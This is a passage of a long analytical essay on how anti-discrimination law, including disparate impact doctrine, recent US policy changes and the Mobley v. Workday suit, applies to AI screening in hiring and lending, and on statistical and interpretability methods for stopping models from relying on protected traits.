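Some companies have been more cautious than this reading requires. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2012 that Evolv, a firm that analyzed hiring data, found that call-center workers who lived far from work were more likely to quit. Evolv left distance out of its scores in the United States because it could be linked to race.

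In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), Pauline Kim argues that a correlation with job performance should not be enough for an employer to defend a model as job related, because a model built from such correlations would always pass. Someone who designs a typing test for typists has a reason to expect it to work, but a data-mined pattern may have no such reason behind it and may exist only because of who happened to be in the records. Kim would require the employer to show that the model is statistically sound and that flaws in the data are not causing the gap between groups.

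At least one appeals court has asked for more than a correlation between test results and job performance. Philadelphia's transit authority required applicants for its police force to run a mile and a half in 12 minutes, which far more men than women could do. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), the court held that the cutoff had to measure the minimum needed to do the job successfully, even if faster runners made better officers. The authority later persuaded the courts that its cutoff met this standard. By the same reasoning, an employer could not raise a model's cutoff simply because higher scorers do better.

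Under British law, a rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage is lawful if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. To apply this to models, Sargeant and Magnusson propose separating real differences in risk from errors in estimating it. Suppose that men and women with the same income and payment history default equally often, 10% of the time, but a model estimates 10% for the men and 14% for the women because its training data included few women. Avoiding defaults is a legitimate aim, but overestimating the women's risk by four points does not serve it. Sargeant and Magnusson would test whether such errors are equal across groups when comparing people who are alike in the respects that may legitimately count.

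The most lenient answer came from the Office of Legal Counsel, which argued in June 2026 that a practice is a business necessity if it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose, and that courts should presume aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores to be job related. On this reading, an employer must show only that using its model is not arbitrary, not that the model predicts well. That is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Court demanded evidence for a high-school diploma requirement even though it is not irrational to think that graduates might make better workers.

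Accuracy is a good defense against the charge that a practice is arbitrary, but it does not show that the practice is necessary, because another practice might predict equally well. The third step is therefore the most important for AI systems.

### Two screens with the same number of mistakes

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs at a company that can use either of two AI screens to choose 600 people to interview. Each screen would pass 60 unsuitable applicants.

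| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Men who pass | 400 (80%) | 330 (66%) |
| Women who pass | 200 (40%) | 270 (54%) |
| Everyone who passes | 600 | 600 |
| Unsuitable people among them | 60 | 60 |
| Women's pass rate divided by men's | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Both screens give the company 540 suitable candidates. Screen A falls far below the four-fifths mark of 0.80, and screen B just clears it. If the screens cost the same to run, it is hard to argue that the company needs screen A.

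The two screens can be equally good because they make different mistakes. Screen A might weigh an unbroken work history heavily and so reject women who took time off to raise children, while screen B relies more on samples of applicants' work. The company cannot legally get the same result by giving women a lower cutoff on screen A, because Title VII has barred employers since 1991 from using cutoffs that differ by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

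After the switch, at least 70 men who would have passed screen A fail screen B, and some of them are probably suitable. They could ask why their chances should fall to improve a ratio. The company can reply that it had no more reason to trust screen A's judgment of them, since both screens were wrong equally often overall. That is a good answer if the company chose screen B for its better evidence, but a weaker one if the ratio was the only reason.

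The case is easy because the screens tie exactly. Lending is a harder case. With data on both missed payments and the discount chain, the hypothetical lender accepts 680 of its 1,000 applicants and earns $4,420. If it uses only missed payments, it accepts 760 and earns $4,380. Eighty more people get loans, 68 of them repay, and the lender's profit falls by $40, or less than 1%.

Whether the second model counts as an alternative depends on how strictly the law compares the two. Under the US credit rules in force until July 2026, which NCLC reproduces, a lender could defend a practice only if its business need "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by means with less unequal effects. A judge applying those rules could find a difference of $40 in $4,420 too small to matter. The Office of Legal Counsel, writing about employment, would require the alternative to be equally effective, counting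 its cost, and would side with the employer whenever the alternative's effectiveness is reasonably debatable. Under that standard, the $40 would probably be enough for the discount chain to win.

### Looking for a better model

Computer scientists have found that a task usually has many possible models with about the same overall accuracy, like screens A and B, and that these models can differ a good deal in whom they reject. Emily Black, Kim, Barocas and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that a less discriminatory alternative will therefore almost always exist, and that companies should have a duty to look for one before they use a model.

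Other researchers have tested this on data. Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani (2021) studied predictions used in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety, and found that they could greatly reduce the gaps in error rates with little or no loss of accuracy. But they did this by setting separate cutoffs for different groups, which Title VII forbids for employment tests. Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun (2024) developed a method for lenders that either finds a less discriminatory model of a simple type or proves that there is no less discriminatory model of that type. On several consumer-finance datasets, they found that ordinary ways of building models can produce gaps that the lender's business does not require. These studies cover a limited number of datasets, so they do not show how common such avoidable gaps are in the models that employers and lenders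 use.

A search can also find apparent improvements that are due to chance. Suppose that screen B's true pass rates are 66% for men and 54% for women. In a new batch of 1,000 applicants, chance alone would push the ratio below 0.80 about one time in three, and the number of unsuitable people among 600 who pass would usually fall between 46 and 74. If a company tries thousands of models and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that model's gap will be small partly by luck. Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Barocas, in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that the problem is worse for anyone who judges a model only by past data, because with hindsight one can always construct a rule that would have done better. They conclude that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory alternative will work and that courts need a standard of reasonableness.

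Searching among similar models can also miss the best solution, which may be to predict a different outcome. The health-care system that underestimated Black patients' needs predicted costs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who exposed the problem in 2019, worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, and the measure of bias fell by 84%. Narrowing a gap between groups also doesn't always help anyone, since a lender can close a gap in approval rates by refusing more white applicants without accepting any more Black ones.

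The law is less clear about who should search for a less discriminatory alternative. Under Title VII the person suing has to identify one, although the employer has the data and the model. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, has expected employers to search too. Johnston, one of its lawyers, wrote in a staff letter that studies justifying a test should examine other procedures that could reduce the test's disparate impact.

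Even a company that agrees to be monitored may disagree with its monitors about what their findings require. The online lender Upstart let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending model for fairness. The firm found an alternative model that would have reduced the gap in approvals between Black and white applicants, but it and Upstart could not agree on how much accuracy a lender has to give up.

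### Federal agencies abandon the test

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement. Its central complaint, as quoted by the Justice Department, is that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups fare differently. The three steps do not formally create such a presumption, since an employer can defend itself at the second. But justifying a test takes a lot of work. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer that relies on a test's power to predict job performance has to document 34 "essential" items, by the Office of Legal Counsel's count. To avoid that work, an employer may instead adjust how many people it selects from each group.

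The change extended to credit a year later. In a rule published on April 22, 2026, and in force since July 21, the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B, which had included it since 1977. The final rule was nearly identical to the proposal, which had drawn more than 60,000 comments in 32 days. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026), the CFPB argued that ECOA, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not permit claims based on effects.

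ECOA's wording gives the CFPB some support. In *Inclusive Communities* the Court relied on a phrase in the Fair Housing Act about making homes "otherwise" unavailable, which refers to results, and ECOA has no similar phrase. The history favors the critics. As NCLC points out, congressional reports from the 1970s show that Congress wanted the approach in *Griggs* to apply to credit, eight federal bodies accepted this in 1994, and Congress amended ECOA several times without objecting. Courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of a statute since 2024, so a judge could still allow a claim based on effects.

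In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel argued that the EEOC's employment guidelines are unconstitutional because nearly every hiring practice has unequal effects on some group, and employers who fear lawsuits will make decisions by race to even out the results. The office would keep the effects test only to expose practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination. It would therefore require proof that the specific practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists.

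New Haven's exam showed that the worry about quotas is real. But choosing between screens A and B before anyone applies is different from throwing out results after people have earned them, and Kim has argued in later work that the law should treat the two differently. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) says the doctrine has led employers to adopt more rigorous standards for choosing staff. It also argues that the opinion takes away workers' ability to ask whether a harmful policy is justified. If the law aims only to uncover hidden motives, a company that carelessly buys a bad screen has little to fear.

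The opinion does not bind courts. Lawyers and economists told Bloomberg Government that workers can still sue under Title VII and states can enforce their own laws (*DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, 2026). Some legal scholars think the opinion is preparation for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*. Labor economists also said that fewer new clients had requested broad audits for unequal results in recent years. Without these audits, companies won't learn that they have a screen like A.

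Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026, arguing that the rule conflicts with ECOA and that the agency did not properly answer the comments. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in federal court in Boston on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). They also challenge the rule's limits on lending programs for disadvantaged groups.

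An applicant's rights depend on the kind of loan and the state. Someone refused a mortgage can still bring an effects claim under the Fair Housing Act, but someone refused a credit card may have to rely on state law, which NCLC describes as strong in New York, Massachusetts and a few other places. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Since October, employers in Connecticut cannot defend against a discrimination claim by pointing out that they used an automated tool.

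### Colorado and the "suppression of accuracy"

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on algorithmic discrimination, which required companies that make or use AI for important decisions to take measures against it. In May 2026 the governor signed SB 26-189, which replaced that law. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, explains that the new law judges AI systems used in housing, employment, lending and other critical decisions by existing federal and state civil rights laws. A system's effects therefore still matter wherever one of those laws recognizes them.

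Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, had already named the original law as an example of a state law that might force AI models to produce false results. The order also required the FTC to explain when federal law against deceiving consumers overrides such state laws. The FTC released a draft on July 1, 2026, almost four months late.

The FTC reasons in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that AI companies lead customers to expect accurate answers. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal may therefore be deceiving them, and complying with a state law is no excuse. According to *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the FTC thinks Colorado's new law raises concerns similar to those raised by the old one. The new law might make developers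 liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their products, and developers might then alter the outputs to protect themselves.

The FTC approved the draft by a 2-0 vote and took comments until July 31. The Federal Register lists it as a proposal with no effective date, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

The theory applies to fewer cases than its title suggests. An employer that replaces screen A with screen B does not suppress accuracy, because the two are equally accurate. A developer that corrects for supervisors' biased ratings makes the predictions truer. The theory covers only a developer that knowingly gives up accuracy to narrow a gap, as the lender would by dropping the discount chain, and doesn't tell the customers who rely on the predictions. The FTC accepts that even this developer would avoid deception by adequately disclosing the tradeoff,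 though a disclosure buried in the terms of service would not count.

Moriarty concludes that a company can obey both Colorado and the FTC by disclosing what it does, so the case for overriding the state law is weak. Moriarty also finds that the FTC stops short of saying that any state law conflicts with federal law. Arnold & Porter is more cautious, noting that the FTC could argue that state laws press developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully, and that a court might accept this as an obstacle to federal policy. The firm also notes that the draft does not clearly define words such as "accuracy" and "objectivity". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

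### Mobley v. Workday

The largest test of these rules in hiring is a lawsuit that Derek Mobley brought against Workday in 2023. He says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that its AI screening discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only sells software. The court rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency but accepted that it could be an "agent" of the employers, because they had plausibly delegated to it some of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

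In May 2025 the court allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025), and more than 15,000 have done so. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion expressly excludes age discrimination, so it does not apply to this claim. In June 2026 the judge also kept claims under California law in the case because Workday has its headquarters there (Hoff, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, 2026).

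On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer decides whether to turn them on, and that for most of the 15,000 applicants there is no evidence that any of the features scored them. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it.

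These arguments concern the first of the three steps, which requires identifying a particular practice and proving that it caused a gap. Workday also points out that applicants describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. This similarity is weak evidence either way, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected, and a biased screen would show up in the rejection rates.

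The plaintiffs will also have trouble with the third step. Workday has tested its software for bias, but a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the results, according to Law360. If those tests compared alternatives, the plaintiffs, who have to identify one, cannot see the results.

The court will hear both of Workday's requests on March 9, 2027. If it grants them, applicants could still sue individually, but each would need statistics on thousands of other people to show that a screen had an unequal effect.

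## Training a system not to rely on a ground

Whether a limit on grounds comes from a statute or from a company's own principles, someone has to build a model that complies with it. Deleting the excluded feature before training produces a blind model, which never receives the feature but can still rely on it through proxies.

### Why deleting a feature fails

Suppose a second lender has 1,000 applicants, half of whom belong to a group, Z, that the lender is not allowed to take into account. The lender knows who has recently moved house. In Z, 80% of applicants have moved, compared with 20% of the others. Each applicant's risk of default starts at 5%. A recent move adds 5 percentage points, and belonging to Z adds 10.

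| | In Z | Not in Z | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent move | 80 of 400 default (20%) | 10 of 100 default (10%) | 90 of 500 default (18%) |
| No recent move | 15 of 100 default (15%) | 20 of 400 default (5%) | 35 of 500 default (7%) |

A blind model can learn only from the last column. It gives movers a score of 18% and everyone else 7%, a gap of 11 points, although a move adds only 5 points to anyone's risk. The other 6 points arise because moving is a stand-in for belonging to Z. Members of Z make up 80% of movers and 20% of people who have not moved, a difference of 60 percentage points, and belonging to Z adds 10 points of risk, so the model adds 0.6 × 10 = 6 points to the gap. This can happen without anyone at the lender intending it. The 100 movers outside Z are also harmed, because the model gives them a score of 18% when their true risk is 10%.

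The lender could delete the move as well, but then it would have no information left. Real records pose the same problem. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, studied 264,379 New York City criminal cases from 2008 to 2013, all against Black or white men released before trial. Nearly every feature that bail tools use was correlated with race. For example, 12% of the white defendants and 4% of the Black defendants faced a drunk-driving charge. In a model of who would miss a court date, such a charge lowered the predicted risk by 6.4 points when the model included race. Without race, it lowered the risk by 7.2 points, because the charge then also served as a sign that the defendant was white.

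The usual practice is still to delete the feature. None of the eight criminal-justice tools that Yang and Dobbie reviewed uses race. Three also leave out features correlated with race, such as education or neighborhood, but the tools still use current charges and criminal records, which are also correlated with race.

*Algorithmic Bias and Historical Injustice* (Matthew, Miller and Tucker, 2024) found that an online ad-targeting algorithm was better at identifying Black users in former slave states, because their engagement with cultural content set them apart more clearly there. It concludes that restricting the collection of racial data will not work. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) predicts that the problem will grow as data sets get bigger and AI systems improve.

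### Training on a trait and then averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that uses the trait in training so that it cannot affect the scores. It has two steps:

1. Train the model on everything, including Z. It learns that a move adds 5 points and Z adds 10.
2. When scoring applicants, replace each person's value for Z with the average for all applicants, which is 0.5.

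A mover then gets 5 + 5 + (10 × 0.5) = 15%, and anyone else gets 10%. The 5-point gap is what a move adds by itself.

In symbols, let f(x, z) be the true risk of a person with move status x and group z. The two models compute:

Blind model: Σ P(z | x) × f(x, z)

Averaged model: Σ P(z) × f(x, z)

The blind model in effect infers each applicant's group from the move, whereas the averaged model uses the same mix of groups for everyone. Insurance researchers use the same averaging, and *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) contrasts the "unawareness" price with the "discrimination-free" one. An insurer may choose a different mix of groups, for example to make total premiums match total claims.

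If each default in the invented case costs the lender $60 and fees cover the expected losses, the blind model charges movers $10.80 and everyone else $4.20. The averaged model charges movers $9 and everyone else $6. Both raise $7,500 without any adjustment. Group Z pays $540 less in total under the averaged model, because most movers belong to it. But the 100 members of Z who have not moved each pay $1.80 more, and the 100 movers outside Z each save $1.80. The method protects people from being charged for a proxy, but it does not help every member of the group.

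The averaged model is also less accurate. It gives movers a score of 15%, but they default 18% of the time. A lender that accepts anyone with a score below 16% would take on all 500 movers, expect 75 defaults and get 90. A model using both features improves the Brier score compared with giving everyone 12.5%. The blind model achieves 65% of that improvement, and the averaged model achieves 46%.

The loss can be much smaller in practice. Yang and Dobbie simulated releasing the half of New York defendants with the lowest predicted risk of missing court.

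| Model | Black defendants among those released | Released defendants who miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Leaves race out | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Averages race out | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Learns from white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

These models lost little accuracy partly because they were weak to begin with. Even with race included, the features explained only 4.5% of the variation in who missed court. Averaging also improves on deletion by only 0.9 percentage points, and that benefit almost disappears if the city releases 90% of defendants.

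Averaging also assumes that the records are accurate. If police arrest innocent members of Z more often than other innocent people, members of Z will have more arrests on record, and averaging won't reduce the weight of each one. Yang and Dobbie know of no systematic cure for such errors. The model in the last row of the table partly addresses them. It uses data on white defendants, whose records biased policing may have distorted less, to learn what an arrest record predicts, and applies the result to everyone. But an undeserved arrest still raises a Black defendant's predicted risk by as much as an arrest raises a white defendant's.

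Pennsylvania's sentencing commission has come close to using the method. According to its interim report, race and county both predicted reoffending, and the commission controlled for both in its analysis but left them off its risk scale.

Zhu (2024), in *Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, generalizes the idea. A regulator can pick any fixed mix of groups and require the decision-maker to score everyone as if they had that blended identity. Zhu calls this rule "mistaken identity" and shows that it benefits the disfavored group wherever employers and workers are stuck in a self-confirming pattern of distrust, as they can be in Coate and Loury's model. The rule depends on access to the employer's beliefs about each group. A regulator can inspect the scores a model would give the same person in different groups, but not a manager's private beliefs.

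### Using a trait in order to ignore it

A model trained on race can be accused of using race. Under the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution, courts apply strict scrutiny to most racial classifications by government, which requires a compelling purpose and narrowly drawn means. Yang and Dobbie argue that strict scrutiny should not apply to this method, because two people who differ only in race receive the same final score. They add that the method would pass strict scrutiny even if it did apply, because it corrects for bias in the data. When they wrote, no court had settled the question.

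Prince and Schwarcz list models of this kind among possible remedies for proxy discrimination, but they acknowledge that the process discriminates by protected group to spare people the effects of such discrimination.

Regulation B generally bars US lenders from asking about an applicant's race, religion, national origin or sex, except for mortgages, so most private lenders lack the data that the first step requires. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) addresses a similar problem in insurance, where privacy protection may leave a company with only blurred information about protected traits.

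British law is more accommodating. Sargeant and Magnusson point out that it does not generally forbid companies from knowing or considering a protected characteristic. Courts ask whether the characteristic was the reason for worse treatment, so training a system on data that includes sex is not automatically unlawful, and removing sex from the data does not guarantee that the company is safe from liability. But British authorities have not issued guidance on using protected characteristics in automated decisions, so a lender that tries the method takes a legal risk there too.

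### Choosing features that add something of their own

A company can look for features that need no correction instead of correcting a proxy's weight. Mukhopadhyay (2021), in *InfoGram and Admissible Machine Learning*, calls a feature admissible if it predicts the outcome well and shares little of its predictive information with protected traits. An infogram plots each feature as a point. One axis measures how much information the feature gives about the outcome by itself, and the other measures how much it adds once the protected traits are known. The analyst keeps the features that score well on both.

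The second quantity is called conditional mutual information. If Y is the outcome, X the feature and S the protected traits, then:

MI(Y, X | S) = H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, X)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, so the formula gives how much X reduces uncertainty about Y once S is known. Mukhopadhyay estimates this by training one model on S alone and another on S and X together, then comparing the probabilities that the two models assigned to what happened to each person.

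For the invented lender, a recent move provides about 0.021 bits of information about default, but only about 0.003 bits once the model knows who belongs to Z. Roughly 84% of the move's information therefore overlaps with Z. With better features, such as missed payments, the lender would probably drop the move altogether and lose the 5 points that the move predicts by itself. Train-then-average would keep those points.

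Mukhopadhyay's example uses 30,000 customers of a Taiwanese bank, with sex and age as the protected traits. His method selected two features, both about whether the customer had paid on time in recent months. A decision tree with four questions then predicted default with 82.65% accuracy, compared with 83% for a neural network in an earlier study. The difference is small, but a model that predicted repayment for every customer would have been about 78% accurate.

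The simple tree helps a lender that must explain its refusals. But an infogram scores features one at a time. A person's first name, district and favorite radio station might each reveal little about ethnicity, yet together nearly reveal it. Mukhopadhyay's sense of "admissible" is also narrower than the moral one. Shopping at a certain chain would count as admissible if it had no connection with a protected trait, even if someone like Kevin Johnson objected to its use.

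### Blocking unfair paths

Causal methods begin with a diagram of what influences what. In 2017 Matt Kusner and colleagues called a prediction counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, even with all the changes this would have made to their life.

Suppose members of Z move more because landlords evict them more readily. Someone in Z who has moved might not have moved as a member of the other group, so the lender cannot simply count the move. It could instead compare each person with their own group. Since 80% of Z and 20% of the other group have moved, a mover is 0.2 above the average in Z and 0.8 above it in the other group. At 5 points per move, a mover gets 1 point in Z and 4 points in the other group. The average score is then the same in both groups. But the lender needs to know each applicant's group when it decides, and it scores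 movers differently because of their groups. American courts would probably treat that as disparate treatment.

Kusner and colleagues tested their approach on records of about 22,000 American law students. The typical error in predicting first-year grades, on a standardized scale, was 0.87 for a model that used race and sex, 0.89 for one that left them out, and 0.92 and 0.93 for two counterfactually fair models.

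Other researchers allow some influences of a trait to count. In 2017, Niki Kilbertus and colleagues distinguished proxies from "resolving" variables, whose link with the trait people accept as legitimate. In the Berkeley admissions case, a person would treat the choice of department as resolving if they thought women freely chose more competitive departments, but not if they thought schools and families steered them there. Silvia Chiappa's 2019 method applies this distinction to each path in the diagram and corrects a variable only for the trait's influence along unfair paths.

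If the diagram is right, these methods guarantee that a blocked path makes no difference to the score. But we often cannot tell from the data which diagram is right. Members of Z might move more because landlords evict them, or because they live in cities where everyone moves often. The lender's table would look the same in both cases, but a correction is needed if evictions are the cause and may not be if the cities are. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's criticism of treating race and sex as switches applies most directly to Kusner's definition.

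### Removing every trace of the trait

A model can also learn from a version of the data that contains no information about Z. One way to produce such a version is adversarial training, in which one network rewrites each person's record and another, the adversary, learns to predict the person's group from the rewritten version. The first network learns to keep the record useful while making the adversary's predictions inaccurate.

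An adversary's failure to detect a trait does not prove that the information is gone, since a stronger or differently built adversary might still find it. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, note that adversarial methods often remove a trait incompletely. Another family of methods, linear erasure, comes with mathematical proofs, but they cover only detectors that add up weighted signals, and a more flexible detector can often recover the trait.

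Simai and colleagues train an encoder to compress a record and a decoder to rebuild the original from the compressed version plus the trait. They penalize any statistical dependence between the compressed version and the trait. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the dependence is zero, no detector can find the trait in the compressed version, and everything else about the record survives. When they removed gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, the resulting representations predicted people's professions better than those from earlier methods that leaked the same amount of gender information.

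Training may not reach those ideal conditions, as Simai and colleagues acknowledge. Their proof also assumes that everything else about a person is independent of the trait. In a simulation, small departures from this assumption did little damage. The invented lender's data depart from it much further, since 80% of one group and 20% of the other have moved. A version of the move that carries no information about Z must be the same for everyone, so every applicant gets 12.5%.

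A milder option is to penalize the model during training for any difference between the groups' average scores. The lender can make the penalty as strong or as weak as it likes. The blind model's average scores are 15.8% for Z and 9.2% for the others, a gap of 6.6 points. If the model can use only the move, it would have to halve the gap between its scores for movers and everyone else, to 5.5 points, in order to halve the gap between the groups.

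### Which view each method serves

The same four applicants receive quite different scores under these methods.

| Method | In Z, moved | Not in Z, moved | In Z, not moved | Not in Z, not moved | Share of possible accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use everything | 20% | 10% | 15% | 5% | 100% |
| Delete Z | 18% | 18% | 7% | 7% | 65% |
| Train, then average | 15% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 46% |
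| Compare with own group | 13.5% | 16.5% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9% |
| Remove all information about Z | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% |

Someone who thinks any accurate predictor may count will choose the top row. If a law forbids a ground, deletion complies only in the narrowest sense, because the lender never consults the trait but movers are still penalized for it. Train-then-average is closer to what Raz meant by an exclusionary reason. It gives a definite meaning to setting a fact aside in a statistical model, since group membership cannot change the score directly or through the move, while the move keeps the weight it has by itself.

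The causal methods suit people who object to predictions that rest on past injustice, because they let a lender disregard an applicant's move if evictions explain it and count it otherwise. The result depends on which theory of injustice the person drawing the causal diagram holds. Loi and colleagues, for example, would probably accept counting the move even if the evictions were unjust, provided that moving would also make repayment harder in a just society.

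Removing all information about Z aims at equal results, as does a heavy penalty on the gap. This goes further than disparate impact law, which allows a justified gap. None of the methods would satisfy someone who rejects judging people by group statistics, since even the averaged 15% describes what people with a recent move tend to do.

The view that grounds must be acceptable to the people judged does not settle which method to use, but it can determine which feature the lender treats as Z. With train-then-average, Z need not be a protected characteristic. American Express could have included shopping patterns in training and then given every customer the average value, and the other features would not have acted as proxies for where customers shopped.

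### Systems that read text

A language model reads text, so its input has no race or sex column to delete. An employer can remove the name from a résumé, but the colleges, clubs and places it mentions, and its writing style, can still indicate the applicant's race or sex. The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to ignore both.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how well warnings against bias work in hiring decisions. They gave models real résumés under names that suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings, from a brief reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. When the prompts gave little other context, the warnings worked, and the models treated the groups almost alike.

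The researchers then added details a real employer would supply, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates grew from 2% to 11% in the open model Mistral Small. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6% to 9%. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but it came back when the researchers also instructed them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps always favored Black over white candidates and women over men. They stayed about as large when the researchers cut the phrases about diversity from Meta's text.

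Removing names did not solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or a mostly white university, such as Georgetown or Emory. The models favored candidates from the Black colleges. A college can signal prestige or region as well as race, but an edit that targeted only race and sex reduced the effect, which suggests that race was part of the cause.

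That edit works on activations, the numbers a model computes between reading a text and answering. For race, it has four steps:

1. Run the model on short synthetic texts that signal one race or the other, and average the activations for each.
2. Subtract one average from the other to find the direction in which they differ, and rescale it.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
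4. While the model reads a real résumé, move every activation to the midpoint along that direction and leave the rest unchanged.

If v is an activation, u the direction and b the midpoint, the new activation is v − (v·u − b)u. Suppose texts with white names average 3 along the direction and texts with Black names average 1. The edit then sets every résumé's value along the direction to 2, so, like train-then-average, it gives everyone the same middle value for the trait.

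The edit brought the gaps below 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in all of them, even though the direction came from synthetic texts unrelated to the résumés. It changed average acceptance rates in unbiased settings by at most 1.8%. Karvonen and Marks measured the effect on general ability with MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, about 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B (from 73.2% to 69.5%). A cruder edit, which set the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. *Fairness Pruning* (2026), which proposes locating the neurons that react to demographic signals, also warns that attempts to reduce bias can unintentionally damage other abilities.

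An employer can make such an edit only with access to the model's internals. Karvonen and Marks edited four open models, but a company that rents a closed model has to rely on the developer to do it. The edit also removes only a linear signal, so it has the same limits as linear erasure. Their tests covered two races and two sexes, and the prompts typically had no detailed job descriptions. The tests are good evidence that editing works better than instructions under those conditions, but they don't show that an edited model will ignore race in every situation.

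### Newer models and newer remedies

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored white names by 2.1 percentage points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favored Black names, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex. This is encouraging, but the prompts gave only the employer's name and the job's title, place and date. Karvonen and Marks found that models that show no gap with such simple prompts can show one when the prompts are more realistic.

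The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant seems to substantially increase the effect of race, gender and disability on hiring decisions. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after this training. The training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. The finished models were 13% more likely to choose a woman than an otherwise identical man, and 6% less likely to choose a disabled candidate than a candidate without a disability.

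The percentages are less alarming than they sound, because the raw models gave almost no weight to anything in the profiles. The same training raised the weight on qualifications by 235% to 352%, but the weight on race and sex grew faster, so the developers' training did not teach these models to ignore race and sex. Wang and colleagues think the difference for disability comes partly from the training examples. In the safety data for Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data, examples arguing for a group's equal standing covered disability 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

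A law that forbids race or sex as a ground protects white and male applicants too, so it also applies when a system favors Black or female candidates, even if this may look like a correction for past injustice. An equal interview rate does not prove that a model ignores race. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) examines mortgage decisions by the assistant version of Gemma-3 12B on matched applications that differed only in racially associated names. The outcomes were equal, yet the model's internal representations of the groups still affected decisions when the researchers amplified them. Pushing the model toward one group systematically changed its decisions, while pushing it the other way had little effect. Later training or a cleverly worded prompt might therefore bring the bias back.

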